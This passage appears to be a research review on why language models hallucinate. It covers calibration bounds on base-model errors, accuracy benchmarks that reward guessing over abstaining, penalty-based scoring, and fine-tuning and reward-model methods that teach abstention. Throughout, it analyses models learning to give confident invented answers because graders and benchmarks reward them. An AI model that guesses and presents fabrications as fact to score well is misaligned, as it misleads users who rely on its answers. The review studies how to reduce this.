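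This is possible, but it requires the model to hold something like beliefs about its feedback and to act on them. The amplification formula doesn't need that assumption, since training changes the probabilities of answers directly in proportion to their reward. In their control condition, Wen and colleagues replaced the imitation of human judgement with true correctness, and the model became more accurate and less misleading with no change to its architecture or supposed beliefs. This result also counts against a strong reading of the theory. The two accounts differ on what would happen if a model kept guessing after its reward had turned clearly against guessing. On the incentive account, more training or a smaller β should eventually stop the guessing, but if Xu and colleagues are right, it may not.

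## Error-free pretraining data and accuracy benchmarks

Language models already invent facts, such as people's birthdays, before preference-based fine-tuning begins. Kalai and colleagues prove that cleaning the pretraining corpus cannot fully solve this problem, because a base model would still hallucinate if its corpus contained no false statements. They argue that hallucination persists after later training because of the benchmarks developers use to compare models, not because of preference labels.

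### From producing statements to judging them

Some models never state a falsehood, such as one that responds "I don't know" to everything, so a proof that base models make errors has to use some property of pretraining that rules such models out. That property is a form of calibration, which the proof reaches by turning the language model into a classifier.

Suppose a finite set of plausible statements divides into valid statements, V, and errors, E. The pretraining corpus is a large sample from a source of text that contains only valid statements. Let m(x) be the probability that the model produces statement x, and let err be the probability that it produces an error.

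Now imagine a quiz, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid (IIV). Half of its items come from the source of the pretraining text, and the other half are errors picked at random from E. Nobody trained the language model for this quiz, but its probabilities supply an answer to every item: count x as valid if m(x) is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as invalid otherwise. If err_iiv is the share of the quiz that this rule gets wrong, then

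err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ.

The ratio |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors, which is 1/364 for a birthday. The term δ is the gap between how often the model produces statements with a probability above the cutoff and how often those statements occur in the source text.

The proof considers the two kinds of mistake the rule can make. If the rule accepts an error, that error makes up 1/(2|E|) of the quiz, but the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much. If the rule instead rejects valid statements, suppose they make up 20% of the source text, and therefore 10% of the quiz. When δ is zero, low-probability statements also make up 20% of the model's output. At most |V| of these statements are valid, and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so valid ones account for at most |V|/|E| of the model's output, and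 the rest of the 20% must be false.

The bound is almost exact for a birthday that appears nowhere in the corpus. If we ignore abstention and assume the model gives each of the 365 dates the same probability, 1/365, then every date falls just below the cutoff of 1/364 and the rule rejects them all. The rule is right about the 364 false dates and wrong about the true one, which carries half the weight of the quiz, so err_iiv is 1/2. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The bound is then 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%, and the model's real error rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

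Pretraining tends to make δ small. Its loss is the average of −log m(x) over the corpus, which is lower when the model gives higher probability to the text that occurs there. Suppose we multiply the model's probability for every statement in H by a factor s and rescale so that the total is still 1. At s = 1, the slope of the loss with respect to s is the model's share of output in H minus the share of source text in H, and the size of that slope is δ. If δ isn't zero, a small change in s would lower the loss, so training can still easily improve the model. This assumes the model is flexible enough to make the adjustment, which is plausible for a large neural network.

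*Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Horokh and Rizzo's (2026) notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, checks the bound against models that never hallucinate. For a model that always responds "I don't know", the rule rejects nearly every valid statement, so 2·err_iiv is close to 1. But δ is also close to 1, because the model's only output is a sentence that is rare in ordinary text, so the bound falls to about zero.

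A model that only recites its corpus avoids the error bound in the same way. If the corpus is missing 20% of what the source would produce, then 2·err_iiv and δ are both 0.2. Pretraining would not produce either model, because it heavily penalizes giving almost no probability to text that does occur.

### Facts that appear only once

The bound becomes more useful when we can estimate err_iiv from the corpus. Kalai and colleagues do this for arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which follow no pattern and so can't be inferred from other examples. They count singletons, the questions that the corpus answers exactly once, and divide by the number of training examples to get the singleton rate.

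Suppose a tiny corpus contains ten mentions of birthdays: five of Einstein's, three of Marie Curie's, and one each of two local councillors'. The singleton rate is 2/10, because two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once. A result that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses this rate to estimate the chance that the next mention will be of somebody new. A corpus in which many facts appear only once must therefore be missing many others.

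Kalai and colleagues then use a neat argument to connect the missing facts with err_iiv. The corpus contains no information about a birthday that it never mentions, so one can imagine drawing that birthday at random after training has finished. Whatever the rule does with the possible dates, its expected error on that person is one half. Doubling this gives the share of missing facts, which the singleton rate estimates. With at least 99% probability,

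err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has.

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday questions. The exact minimum depends on N, the number of training examples. With a million examples, the square-root term is almost 12 percentage points, and the guaranteed minimum is below 8%. With a hundred million, the minimum is 18%. The bound can't be raised much, because a simple calibrated learner comes close to it by memorising every answer in the corpus and picking at random for the rest.

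The singletons matter because they indicate how many dates the model never saw. This doesn't imply that the model gets the singletons wrong, since it may well remember a date that it saw once.

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) had earlier proved a similar bound without questions or abstentions. According to the summary in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026), a calibrated model should produce false statements at least as often as new facts appear in its training data. The summary calls a fact that appears once a monofact.

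In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) ran controlled simulations in which hallucination rose roughly linearly with the monofact rate. They also deliberately miscalibrated their models by giving extra weight to some training examples. Upweighting 312 examples, about 6% of the corpus, halved hallucination in some cases. This fits the theory, since greater miscalibration (a larger δ) lowers the bound, but the corpus was tiny and the facts were artificial.

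### What a better corpus can change

Removing false statements from the corpus helps with errors that a model would otherwise copy, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. It does not prevent errors about birthdays that the corpus leaves out, because the theorem assumes a corpus with no false statements.

Adding text can help with obscure facts, but slowly. Suppose the k-th most famous person receives mentions in proportion to k^(−1.5). The share of mentions that are of someone not mentioned before then falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of the corpus size, so halving it takes eight times as much text. The exponent is only an illustration, but any long tail of obscure facts has a similar effect, because new documents also introduce new obscure facts.

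A developer could also add admissions of ignorance to the corpus. The theorem allows for this, but a calibrated model will abstain only as often as the corpus does. If a tenth of the sentences about obscure birthdays say that the date is unknown, the model will abstain on a tenth of the birthdays absent from its training data and guess the rest. These admissions record what their writers didn't know, which is a poor guide to what the model hasn't learned.

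All of this concerns base models. In the preprint, Kalai and colleagues point out that anyone could use a database of questions and answers and a calculator to build a system that never hallucinates, provided that it responds "I don't know" to everything else. They therefore write in OpenAI's summary that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. Yet in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety*, co-author Santosh Vempala calls them inevitable because models "are calibrated to a limited dataset". The two statements are compatible because a model that stays calibrated to its corpus has to hallucinate, but later training can break that calibration.

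A model that abstains well is therefore badly calibrated in the sense of δ, because it outputs "I don't know" much more often than the phrase appears in its corpus. Its confidence may still match how often it is right, and only that match matters for deciding when to abstain, so a developer can give up the calibration in the theorem without losing anything useful.

The singleton rate also does not explain why models often hallucinate references to published work. Real references tend to appear in many places, such as authors' home pages and other papers' bibliographies, so few should be singletons. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly, and they prove a separate bound for that case.

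The theorem supports a narrow part of the claim about preference-based fine-tuning, namely that clean data can't eliminate false answers from a base model. But the proof doesn't include any reward for guessing, so it explains how false answers originate without showing that any later incentive sustains them.

### Why accuracy scores favour guessing

Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". This sets the correctness threshold t to zero, so abstaining is never the best response.

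Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that appeared on four popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine score answers as simply right or wrong: GPQA, MMLU-Pro, IFEval, Omni-MATH, BBH, MATH, MuSR, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam.

The exception is WildBench, in which a language model grades responses to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. According to the grading instructions, a response that doesn't help the user scores 3 or 4, while a fair response with some factual errors or hallucinations scores 5 or 6. An honest "I don't know" may well fall into the lower group. If we take 3.5 for the abstention, 5.5 for the hallucination and 9 for a good answer, then

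t = (3.5 − 5.5)/(9 − 5.5) ≈ −0.57.

The only benchmark of the ten that gives any credit for uncertainty may therefore encourage guessing more than the others do. It also most resembles preference labelling, since the grader judges how helpful a response is without an answer key.

Even on benchmarks with an answer key, t can fall below zero if the grader makes mistakes. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* notes that language models acting as judges often miss subtle inaccuracies and accept fluent hallucinations as correct. If a judge accepts a tenth of wrong answers, a wrong answer scores 0.1 on average while an abstention scores 0, so t is −0.1/0.9, or about −0.11. Human raters who fail to spot errors create the same problem, probably in a more severe form.

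How much a model gains by guessing varies a lot between benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that on multiple-choice tests, random guessing beats abstention even for a model that knows nothing. With four options, a model that guesses on the 40% of questions it doesn't know gains 10 points of accuracy. If the questions are open-ended and only one guess in twenty is right, it gains 2 points.

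These scores do not change a model's weights, and Kalai and colleagues say in OpenAI's summary that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The proposed mechanism is selection, in which developers use benchmark scores to choose between datasets, architectures, training methods and finished models. Suppose two candidates know the answers to the same 60% of questions, and one abstains on the rest while the other guesses and is right 5% of the time. The cautious one scores 60% and the guesser 62%, although 38% of the guesser's answers are false. OpenAI's o4-mini likewise narrowly beat the more cautious GPT-5-mini on accuracy despite making far more errors.

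Extra benchmarks for honesty may not help much if the main ones keep rewarding guesses. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, also reports calibration error, but Kalai and colleagues observe that a model could get a perfect calibration score by answering every question wrongly and stating 0% confidence each time.

The scoring rule necessarily creates the incentive, but its influence on actual models is much less certain. The survey shows how benchmarks award points, but it doesn't measure how often developers rejected a careful model because of them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since early models, and this happened while accuracy dominated the leaderboards. Other parts of development have therefore overcome some of whatever pressure the benchmarks exert.

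### Testing a stated penalty

Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks use an open rubric, which states in the prompt how the grader will score right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. They suggest a sentence like "Answer only if you are > t confident", followed by the penalty for mistakes. A model can then guess when mistakes carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is large.

An experiment on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, tested whether a benchmark would reward a developer for adding a simple safeguard. It used four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. If they do, it returns the first one, and otherwise it abstains.

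The arrows in the table show the change when the safeguard is switched on. The net score gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. The third column shows the share of false answers, which is accuracy minus the unstated net score.

| Model | Right answers (accuracy), rule not stated | False answers, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Net score, rule stated |
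|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The safeguard cut GPT-5's false answers by about two thirds, but it also lowered accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy might well discard it. With a stated penalty, the same safeguard raises all four models' scores.

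Based on a rough estimate from the columns, the safeguard withheld about 10 right answers and 19 wrong ones per hundred questions for Gemini 3 Pro, so roughly a third of the withheld answers were correct. For GPT-5, the share was about a fifth. Withholding an answer with a one-in-three chance of being right makes sense under any rule with t above one third. That corresponds to a penalty of more than half a point, so a benchmark wouldn't need a harsh penalty to reverse the developer's incentive.

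However, the safeguard in the table also raises the net score when nobody tells the model about the penalty (from 0.05 to 0.28 for GPT-5, for instance). The penalty itself therefore makes the safeguard worth adopting, whether or not the rubric is open. Stating the penalty also lets the models adjust by themselves. Without any safeguard, the stated rule raised GPT-5's net score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22.

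Kalai and colleagues also report that the safeguard improves accuracy when the prompt states that there is no penalty, for example from 0.71 to 0.73 for Gemini 3 Pro. But in that condition they changed the safeguard so that the model picked the better of the two answers when they disagreed, instead of abstaining. This is sensible when guessing isn't penalized, but the gain doesn't show that the abstaining version, which is meant to reduce hallucinations, also raises accuracy.

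The models abstained more as the stated penalty rose, but still far too little. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that a model's response to a stated confidence threshold can depend on the wording. Models were told to abstain on multiple-choice questions whenever their confidence was below a given level. With the wording used for GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% above that. With 13 of 20 paraphrases written by another model, Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions when the threshold was 100%.

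*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) distinguishes between open language models abstaining more when errors are penalized more heavily and abstaining at the right confidence threshold. Models may need training to do the latter, and that training is not straightforward. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes an earlier failure to train a single model to follow whatever threshold the prompt contains.

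The experiment's main limitation for the larger question is that it involved no training. It shows which version of a system a benchmark would favour, but not whether changing the benchmark would lead developers to produce models that hallucinate less.

### Objections and early adopters

Abbott, in *"Why language models hallucinate"— according to OpenAI*, responded to the company's summary of the preprint with "I don't buy it." InfoQ's *OpenAI Study Investigates the Causes of LLM Hallucinations and Potential Solutions* (2025) reported disagreement about what counts as a hallucination. This disagreement is less of a problem for the theorem than it might seem. Some people define a hallucination as output with no basis in the training data, and Kalai and colleagues note that their bound covers this definition too, because a false statement has no basis in error-free text.

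Choosing the penalty is harder. Horokh and Rizzo give the example of a wrong birthday, which is harmless in casual conversation but could be dangerous if a hospital uses it to confirm a patient's treatment. A single penalty for all questions would be too strict for some and too lenient for others. An open rubric avoids this problem by including the penalty in the question, so even an arbitrary value is fair to the model. But it doesn't establish which value a model should assume when the prompt doesn't include one.

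Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so tests without a stated rule are closer to real use. A model could score perfectly on tests with open rubrics, which state the rule, and still invent birthdays in ordinary conversation.

Some evaluations have started penalizing wrong answers since the preprint appeared, though they don't always tell the systems being tested about the penalty. Horokh and Rizzo report that Anthropic used the net score in a 2026 evaluation. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a benchmark for systems that answer from retrieved documents, subtracts 4 points for each wrong answer, a penalty based on the confidence targets of Kalai and colleagues. Its designers deliberately don't tell the systems about the penalty because they want to measure how the products behave as sold.

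*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) comes closer to the original proposal. It tested 11 frontier models on questions from three existing datasets (GSM8K, MedQA and GPQA), with stated penalties and an "I don't know" option added.

| Scoring rule | Points for a wrong answer | Threshold t | Does the prompt state the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accuracy | 0 | 0 | Usually not |
| Net score | −1 | 0.50 | Not in its original form |
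| *Why RAGs Hallucinate* | −4 | 0.80 | No |
| Strictest rubric in the SimpleQA experiment | −9 | 0.90 | Yes |
| *Honesty over Accuracy*, example prompt | −100 | 0.99 | Yes |

In every row, a right answer earns 1 point and an abstention earns 0. These are individual evaluations, but Kalai and colleagues wanted the main leaderboards to change. Only changing the leaderboards would alter the incentive they describe, since a developer can report a good net score on one of these evaluations and still choose between models by their accuracy.

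### Two separate sources of pressure

People often cite the paper as evidence that preference-based fine-tuning rewards hallucination, even though the paper includes RLHF, and in the preprint also DPO, among the methods that reduce hallucination. On its account, accuracy benchmarks counteract this reduction.

Other papers combine the two explanations. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* lists benchmarks, leaderboards and reward models together as penalizing abstention. *I-CALM* (2026), which studies ways of encouraging models to abstain, cites separate sources for the claims that leaderboards reward guessing and that RLHF can amplify overconfident language. The two explanations are worth separating because either incentive could sustain guessing without the other.

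Suppose every preference label favours honesty, and the reward model scores an abstention 0.5 points above a false answer. A developer trains two versions that differ only in β, the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Both start by guessing on half of the questions they don't know. By the amplification formula, the version with β = 0.1 ends up guessing on less than 1% of those questions, and the version with β = 0.5 on 27%. If 40% of all questions are unknown and one guess in twenty is right, the second version's accuracy is about half a percentage point higher, but it gives false answers to about 10% of all questions, against 0.3% for the first. A developer who selects by accuracy would still choose the second version, even though the labels favoured honesty.

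If every leaderboard adopted open rubrics but labellers still preferred a convincing date to an admission of ignorance, a model could learn to abstain when the prompt states a penalty, as benchmark prompts would, and to guess in ordinary conversations, which state none. It would then score well on the benchmarks and still please the labellers. Preference labels would have the most influence in ordinary conversations, which is where users encounter hallucinations.

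Better labels would therefore still be necessary even with better benchmarks. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a right answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. If labellers applied that ranking correctly, t would be above zero in conversations as well, but they can only apply it to errors they notice.

The two kinds of pressure can also overlap. One of the reward models used by Wen and colleagues was trained on user votes from Chatbot Arena, which also produce a leaderboard. A developer who optimizes for such a ranking is exposed to the labellers' bias through both the reward model and the ranking.

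Questions with no right answer can help distinguish the effect of right-or-wrong scoring from that of preference labels. If someone asks for the birthday of a person who doesn't exist, right-or-wrong scoring gives both a made-up date and an abstention zero, so it provides no reason to prefer the date. Preference labels that favour convincing dates would still reward it. If a model often invents answers to such questions, that would therefore suggest the cause is the labels, or habits left over from pretraining.

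The test doesn't reliably separate the causes, because a model that has learned to guess on answerable questions may also guess on impossible ones. A more reliable test would keep the labels fixed and select between the same candidate models twice, once by accuracy and once by a score that penalizes wrong answers. If both methods chose models that guess equally often, benchmark selection would not be what sustains the guessing.

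## Fine-tuning examples matched to what the model knows

When the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning contain facts the model doesn't know, they can teach it to guess. Developers can avoid this by fitting the examples to what the model knows. Experiments with this approach are the strongest evidence that better data can reduce hallucination.

### Imitating someone who knows more

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, set out the problem in 2021. Suppose a writer who can look up birthdays produces the example answers, and each one gives a date in a confident sentence. The model learns to imitate the writer, but it can't look anything up. If h is the true birthday, which the writer sees and the model does not, the best possible imitation gives each answer x the probability

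P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) · P(h),

where P(h) is the model's own estimate of how likely each birthday is, and P(x | h) is the chance that a writer who had seen h would give answer x. Drawing an answer from this formula is equivalent to picking a birthday at random and then stating it as confidently as someone who had looked it up. A perfect imitator would therefore hallucinate.

If the writer knows less than the model, the model instead learns to leave out information it could have given. The writer and the model can also differ in skill. A model that is worse than the writer at mental arithmetic will use a calculator as rarely as the writer did, and get more sums wrong. Developers get no warning in any of these cases, because the model guesses.

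John Schulman made a similar argument in a talk reported by The Decoder. If a model learned during pretraining that Star Wars is science fiction, an example answer that gives the genre teaches it to express what it knows. If it never learned the title of the film about Han Solo, the correct answer "Solo" teaches it to name a title without knowing one. The same answer could be harmless for a larger model that did learn the title. Whether an example is good therefore depends on what the model knows as well as on whether the answer is correct, and the people who write the examples usually don't know what the model knows. Schulman expected the same problem when a small model is trained on ChatGPT's answers, since ChatGPT knows more.

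Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, adds that the small model may copy ChatGPT's abstentions on questions it could have answered itself.

Example answers can show a model how to admit ignorance but not when, and Schulman expected reinforcement learning to teach it when. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers and is scored on them. If invented answers lose points, the model learns to avoid them on the questions where it would have invented something, without anyone having to list what it knows. Goldberg concludes that reinforcement learning is necessary for factual questions because supervised training "teaches the model to lie". He still finds examples useful, since a model that never produces "I don't know" can never be rewarded for it.

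All of this assumes that invented answers lose points, but Schulman acknowledged that RLHF relies on "what's convincing, what sounds right". He also thought that a reward model trained on rankings gives too little information about how much better one answer is than another to teach a model exactly when to hedge.

Readers of Goldberg's post raised two objections. One was that the supervised model had hallucinated least in the InstructGPT evaluation. But in that evaluation the writer and the model answered from the same text, and Goldberg had excluded such tasks from his argument. The other was that a model whose weights all change during fine-tuning could learn the new facts, as it does in pretraining. Training on the answer "Solo" would then teach the model the title of a film without teaching it to hallucinate.

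### Learning facts it did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested what happens when a model learns such facts. They used PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and short factual questions built from Wikidata, a public database. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question using ten different prompts, each with four worked examples. For each prompt, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 random samples, for a total of 170 answers per question. They used these answers to sort the questions into four categories, then fine-tuned the model on different mixtures of the categories.

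The last two columns of the table show accuracy on new questions after 50 passes through a training set drawn from a single category.

| Category | The model's answers before fine-tuning | Share of questions | Accuracy after training on "maybe known" facts | Accuracy after training on unknown facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer always right | 24% | 98% | 56% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some prompts | 23% | 68% | 37% |
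| Weakly known | Only random samples ever right | 17% | 13% | 12% |
| Unknown | Never right | 36% | 1% | 3% |

The model trained on unknown facts got almost half of the "highly known" questions wrong, though it had answered such questions correctly with every prompt before fine-tuning.

The damage came late in training. The model learned unknown examples much more slowly than known ones, and its accuracy peaked after 5 to 10 passes, when it had learned most of the known examples and few of the others. Removing the unknown examples made almost no difference at that point. As training went on, accuracy followed a simple rule:

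accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u,

where k and u are the known and unknown examples that the model has learned so far, each as a share of the whole training set. If half of the set is unknown, learning that half should cost about 4 points. In the experiment, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes.

So the model could learn the new facts, as Goldberg's reader had supposed, but it became less accurate on others. It also got worse at types of question that weren't in the training set. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming the founders of companies.

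Gekhman and colleagues think the model learns a habit of giving answers that have no basis in what it knows. Some of the errors may also have a more mechanical cause, with the model repeating new facts where they don't belong. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work by Sun and colleagues, who found that newly learned answers become more probable even in irrelevant contexts.

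The experiment is limited evidence about guessing. Because the model answered every question, the results show that p, its chance of being right, fell, but they can't show whether it became less willing to abstain. Gekhman and colleagues also tested only one model, with short answers and no preference-based fine-tuning. Still, they report that the developers of Llama 3 took up the idea and aligned their fine-tuning examples with what the model had learned in pretraining.

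### Relabelling the unknown examples

After sorting the examples this way, a developer could delete the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues also tried keeping them but changing their answers to "I don't know". The table shows the results for a training set in which half of the facts were unknown, as rounded shares of all test questions.

| Labels on the unknown half | Training | Right | False | Abstained |
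|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | Stopped early | 43% | 57% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | Stopped early | 36% | 22% | 41% |
| True answers | 50 passes | 39% | 61% | 0% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 34% | 21% | 44% |

Relabelling changed only the training data, and it cut false answers by about 60% with early stopping and 65% after 50 passes. Out of every 100 questions, the relabelled model with early stopping abstained on 41 and gave about 7 fewer right answers, so perhaps one in six of the withheld answers would have been correct. Abstaining at that rate is worthwhile whenever the correctness threshold t is above about 0.17. An evaluator who chose models by accuracy would still reject the relabelled model, because it scores 36% against 43% for the model trained without relabelling.

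In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation of why relabelling works. When a model trains on a familiar example, it can connect the question to something it learned in pretraining. It can't do this with an unfamiliar example, so it can reduce its training loss only by learning a response that does well on average across all the unfamiliar examples. They call this response a blind guess and predict that the model will fall back on it whenever a new question is unfamiliar.

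They tested the prediction with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, whose questions have four options, A to D. In one training set, the answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. On familiar test questions, both of the resulting models favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, each model's predictions approached the mix of letters its training set had given for unfamiliar questions, whatever the right answer was.

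On TriviaQA, they counted a question as unfamiliar if the base model got more than six of twelve sampled answers wrong. They compared three training sets:

- The first gave the true answer to every question.
- The second replaced the answers to unfamiliar questions with "I don't know".
- The third contained as many "I don't know" labels as the second, but on randomly chosen questions.

As questions became less familiar, the first model gave more false answers, while the second abstained more often. The third abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. Since the second and third sets contained the same number of admissions of ignorance, the benefit must come from matching those admissions to what the model doesn't know. Experiments with another model, Mistral 7B, gave similar results.

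Sorting examples this way takes a lot of computation. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model responses to categorise their dataset, and the categories apply only to the model that produced those responses. Long answers are even harder to handle, because a biography, for example, can mix familiar and unfamiliar facts, and replacing it with "I don't know" would discard the familiar ones. Somebody would have to write a version that leaves out only the facts unfamiliar to that model.

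### Reward models have gaps in their knowledge too

Schulman recommended reinforcement learning because it avoids the need for such tailored answers. Kang and colleagues first checked that their prediction also holds when the training signal is a reward. They trained one model in each of two runs, where a correct answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. Abstaining also lost 3 points in the first run but scored 0 in the second, so the threshold t was zero in the first and 0.6 in the second. As questions became less familiar, the first model guessed at random and the second abstained. The runs differed only in the reward for abstaining, so they make up half of the two-by-two test proposed earlier, and the models behaved as the claim about incentives predicts.

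These rewards came from an answer key. Checking every fact in long answers is too slow during training, so developers use a reward model, which is a language model with gaps in its own knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to give 1 to correct answers and 0 to incorrect ones. When all the unfamiliar training examples were correct, the reward model learned to give unfamiliar answers high scores, even false ones. When they were all incorrect, it learned to give unfamiliar answers low scores, even true ones.

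A reward model can therefore give an invented biography a high reward even if every label it was trained on was accurate. This happens when most of the training examples it couldn't judge were true, which is likely if a stronger model or a human expert wrote them.

Suppose, as in the experiments on long answers, that each true fact earns 2 points, each false fact loses 3 and an omitted fact counts as 0. If the reward model wrongly accepts a share m of false facts but recognises all the true ones, a false fact earns 5m − 3 on average, and the threshold for including a doubtful fact becomes

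t = (3 − 5m)/(5 − 5m).

If the reward model makes no mistakes, t is 0.6. If it accepts half of the false facts, t drops to 0.2, and if it accepts 60% of them, t drops to zero. Human raters who miss errors have the same effect.

Kang and colleagues therefore wanted a reward model that would err by scoring answers too low rather than too high. Their conservative reward model starts from the same pretrained model as the answering model. They had the answering model write answers, used an automated checker called FActScore to split each answer into facts and verify them, and trained the reward model on the results. The answering model tends to be wrong about unfamiliar subjects, and those subjects are also unfamiliar to the reward model, so most of the unfamiliar examples in the reward model's training set have low scores. The reward model learns to give low scores to unfamiliar claims in general.

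For comparison, they trained a standard reward model on answers to the same prompts by GPT-3.5, a separate model from OpenAI. Each reward model learned from 10,000 examples labelled by the same checker. They then used each one to train Llama 2 7B to write biographies and summarise the plots of books and films.

On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model greatly overestimated the true reward, while the conservative one did not. The model trained with the conservative reward model generated about as many true claims as the one trained with the standard reward model, and far fewer false ones. Compared with a model that had only supervised fine-tuning, it generated at least as many true claims and far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, an old puppet show, the supervised model described a small yellow dog and his owner, a boy named Jimmy. The model trained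 with the conservative reward model described the show only as a series of short films featuring puppets.

The result complicates the claim that better data don't change the incentive. The two reward models used the same scoring rule and checker and differed only in the source of their example answers, yet one rewarded invented facts much more than the other. A developer can improve the reward by choosing whose answers to label, without finding more careful labellers. But the labels here recorded whether each fact was true. If people preferred convincing false answers, the unfamiliar examples would no longer have mostly low scores, and the conservative method would lose its advantage.

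### A default that familiarity switches off

In 2025, Anthropic researchers found a plausible mechanism for abstention inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They looked for features, which are patterns of activity in the network that correspond to recognisable concepts, and traced how these features raise or lower one another's activity. When the model continued a text saying that Michael Batkin, an unknown name, "plays the sport of", it wrote "pickleball". When a user asked the model, in its role as an assistant, which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a sports figure of that name.

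A group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default whenever the model responds as an assistant. If the question is about somebody familiar, such as Michael Jordan, features that represent known people and known answers suppress the default, and the model answers "basketball." The researchers tested this by changing the features directly. Activating the "known answer" features for Batkin made the model name a seemingly random sport (sometimes chess), and suppressing them for Jordan sometimes made it express uncertainty.

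This fits the blind guess of Kang and colleagues well. A model fine-tuned to admit ignorance on unfamiliar questions could do so simply by abstaining unless something looks familiar. Fine-tuning would then connect an existing familiarity signal to the decision to answer, and wouldn't have to teach the model what it knows. But the study looked at a finished model, so it can't establish whether the example answers or a later stage of training made the connection.

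Recognizing a name also doesn't guarantee that the model can answer correctly. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. The features for known names were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. Relabelling might help with such cases if the training set included questions about famous people that the model can't answer, because a model that relied on names alone would get those examples wrong. No experiment described here tested this.

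The circuit is only part of the explanation. The researchers had to change the features by large amounts to get interesting effects, and activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline to answer questions about Michael Jordan.

### Can a preference stage undo the gain?

The amplification formula implies that even a mild preference for guessing in the labels of the later preference stage could undo much of what the model learned from matched examples.

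The reward experiment by Kang and colleagues suggests this is possible. Both runs started from a model that had been taught, through example answers, to abstain on 40% of TriviaQA questions or 50% of MMLU questions. When abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer, the trained model ended up guessing on unfamiliar questions anyway. But the experiment is only indirect evidence of what ordinary preference labels would do, because the starting model's abstentions were apparently not matched to what it didn't know, and the rewards came from an answer key.

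The preference data may also reintroduce the imitation problem. Gekhman and colleagues note that DPO may add new knowledge, because it trains the model towards fixed answers that somebody else may have written. A preferred answer full of facts the model doesn't know could encourage it to make things up, even if no labeller compared a guess with an abstention.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurements before and after a preference stage. It tested Tülu 3, a series of open models with a published version after each stage of training, on 20 datasets of questions that a model should sometimes decline to answer. After supervised fine-tuning, Tülu 3 abstained on more of the questions that called for it than the base model did, and it tended to improve further after DPO. But on questions whose context left out necessary information, abstention dropped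 sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the training examples contained too few questions of that kind, which would fit the findings on unfamiliar examples.

Abstention then fell after a third stage, which rewarded verifiably correct answers and used no preference labels, so preference-based fine-tuning did not undo the gain in this case. The results are weaker evidence about matched examples, because nothing indicates that Tülu's developers fitted the supervised examples to what the model knew. Many of the test questions are also ones that no one could answer, whereas the argument about imitation concerns facts that a particular model lacks.

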